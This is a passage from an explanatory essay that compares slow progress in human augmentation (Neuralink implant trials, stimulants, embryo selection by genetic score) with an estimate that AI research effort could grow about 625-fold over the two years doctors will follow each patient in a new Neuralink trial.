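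The trials do offer a small example of later participants benefiting from earlier ones. Threads of Arbaugh's implant pulled back from his brain, and after Neuralink changed its methods, the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* describes how the company used recordings from its participants to train better decoding software. Engineers also moved a model from one participant to another with 99% of it unchanged, and it outperformed the second participant's existing system. This gives some reason to hope that each patient will make the next one's operation safer. But the progress took more than two years and involved a few dozen people, all of whom had a medical reason to accept the risk.

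Other kinds of augmentation had not gone much further. Stimulants can keep a tired person alert. Parents who use in vitro fertilization can choose among embryos by genetic score, but a team led by Ehud Karavani calculated in 2019 that choosing the highest-scoring of ten would gain only about 2.5 IQ points on average. That gain would go to the child, so embryo selection, like Good's breeding scheme, would not augment people already alive.

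AI has moved at a different speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in March 2025 that the research effort of AI systems, counted as the number of human researchers it would take to match them, could keep growing about 25-fold a year once it equaled the human effort, which grows about 4% a year. The estimate assumes that recent trends continue, and the essay expects shortages of electric power and other limits to slow them within a decade. But the 24 months for which doctors will follow each patient in the new Neuralink trial are long enough, at that rate, for AI research effort to multiply by

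25 × 25 = 625,

while human research effort grows by about 8%.
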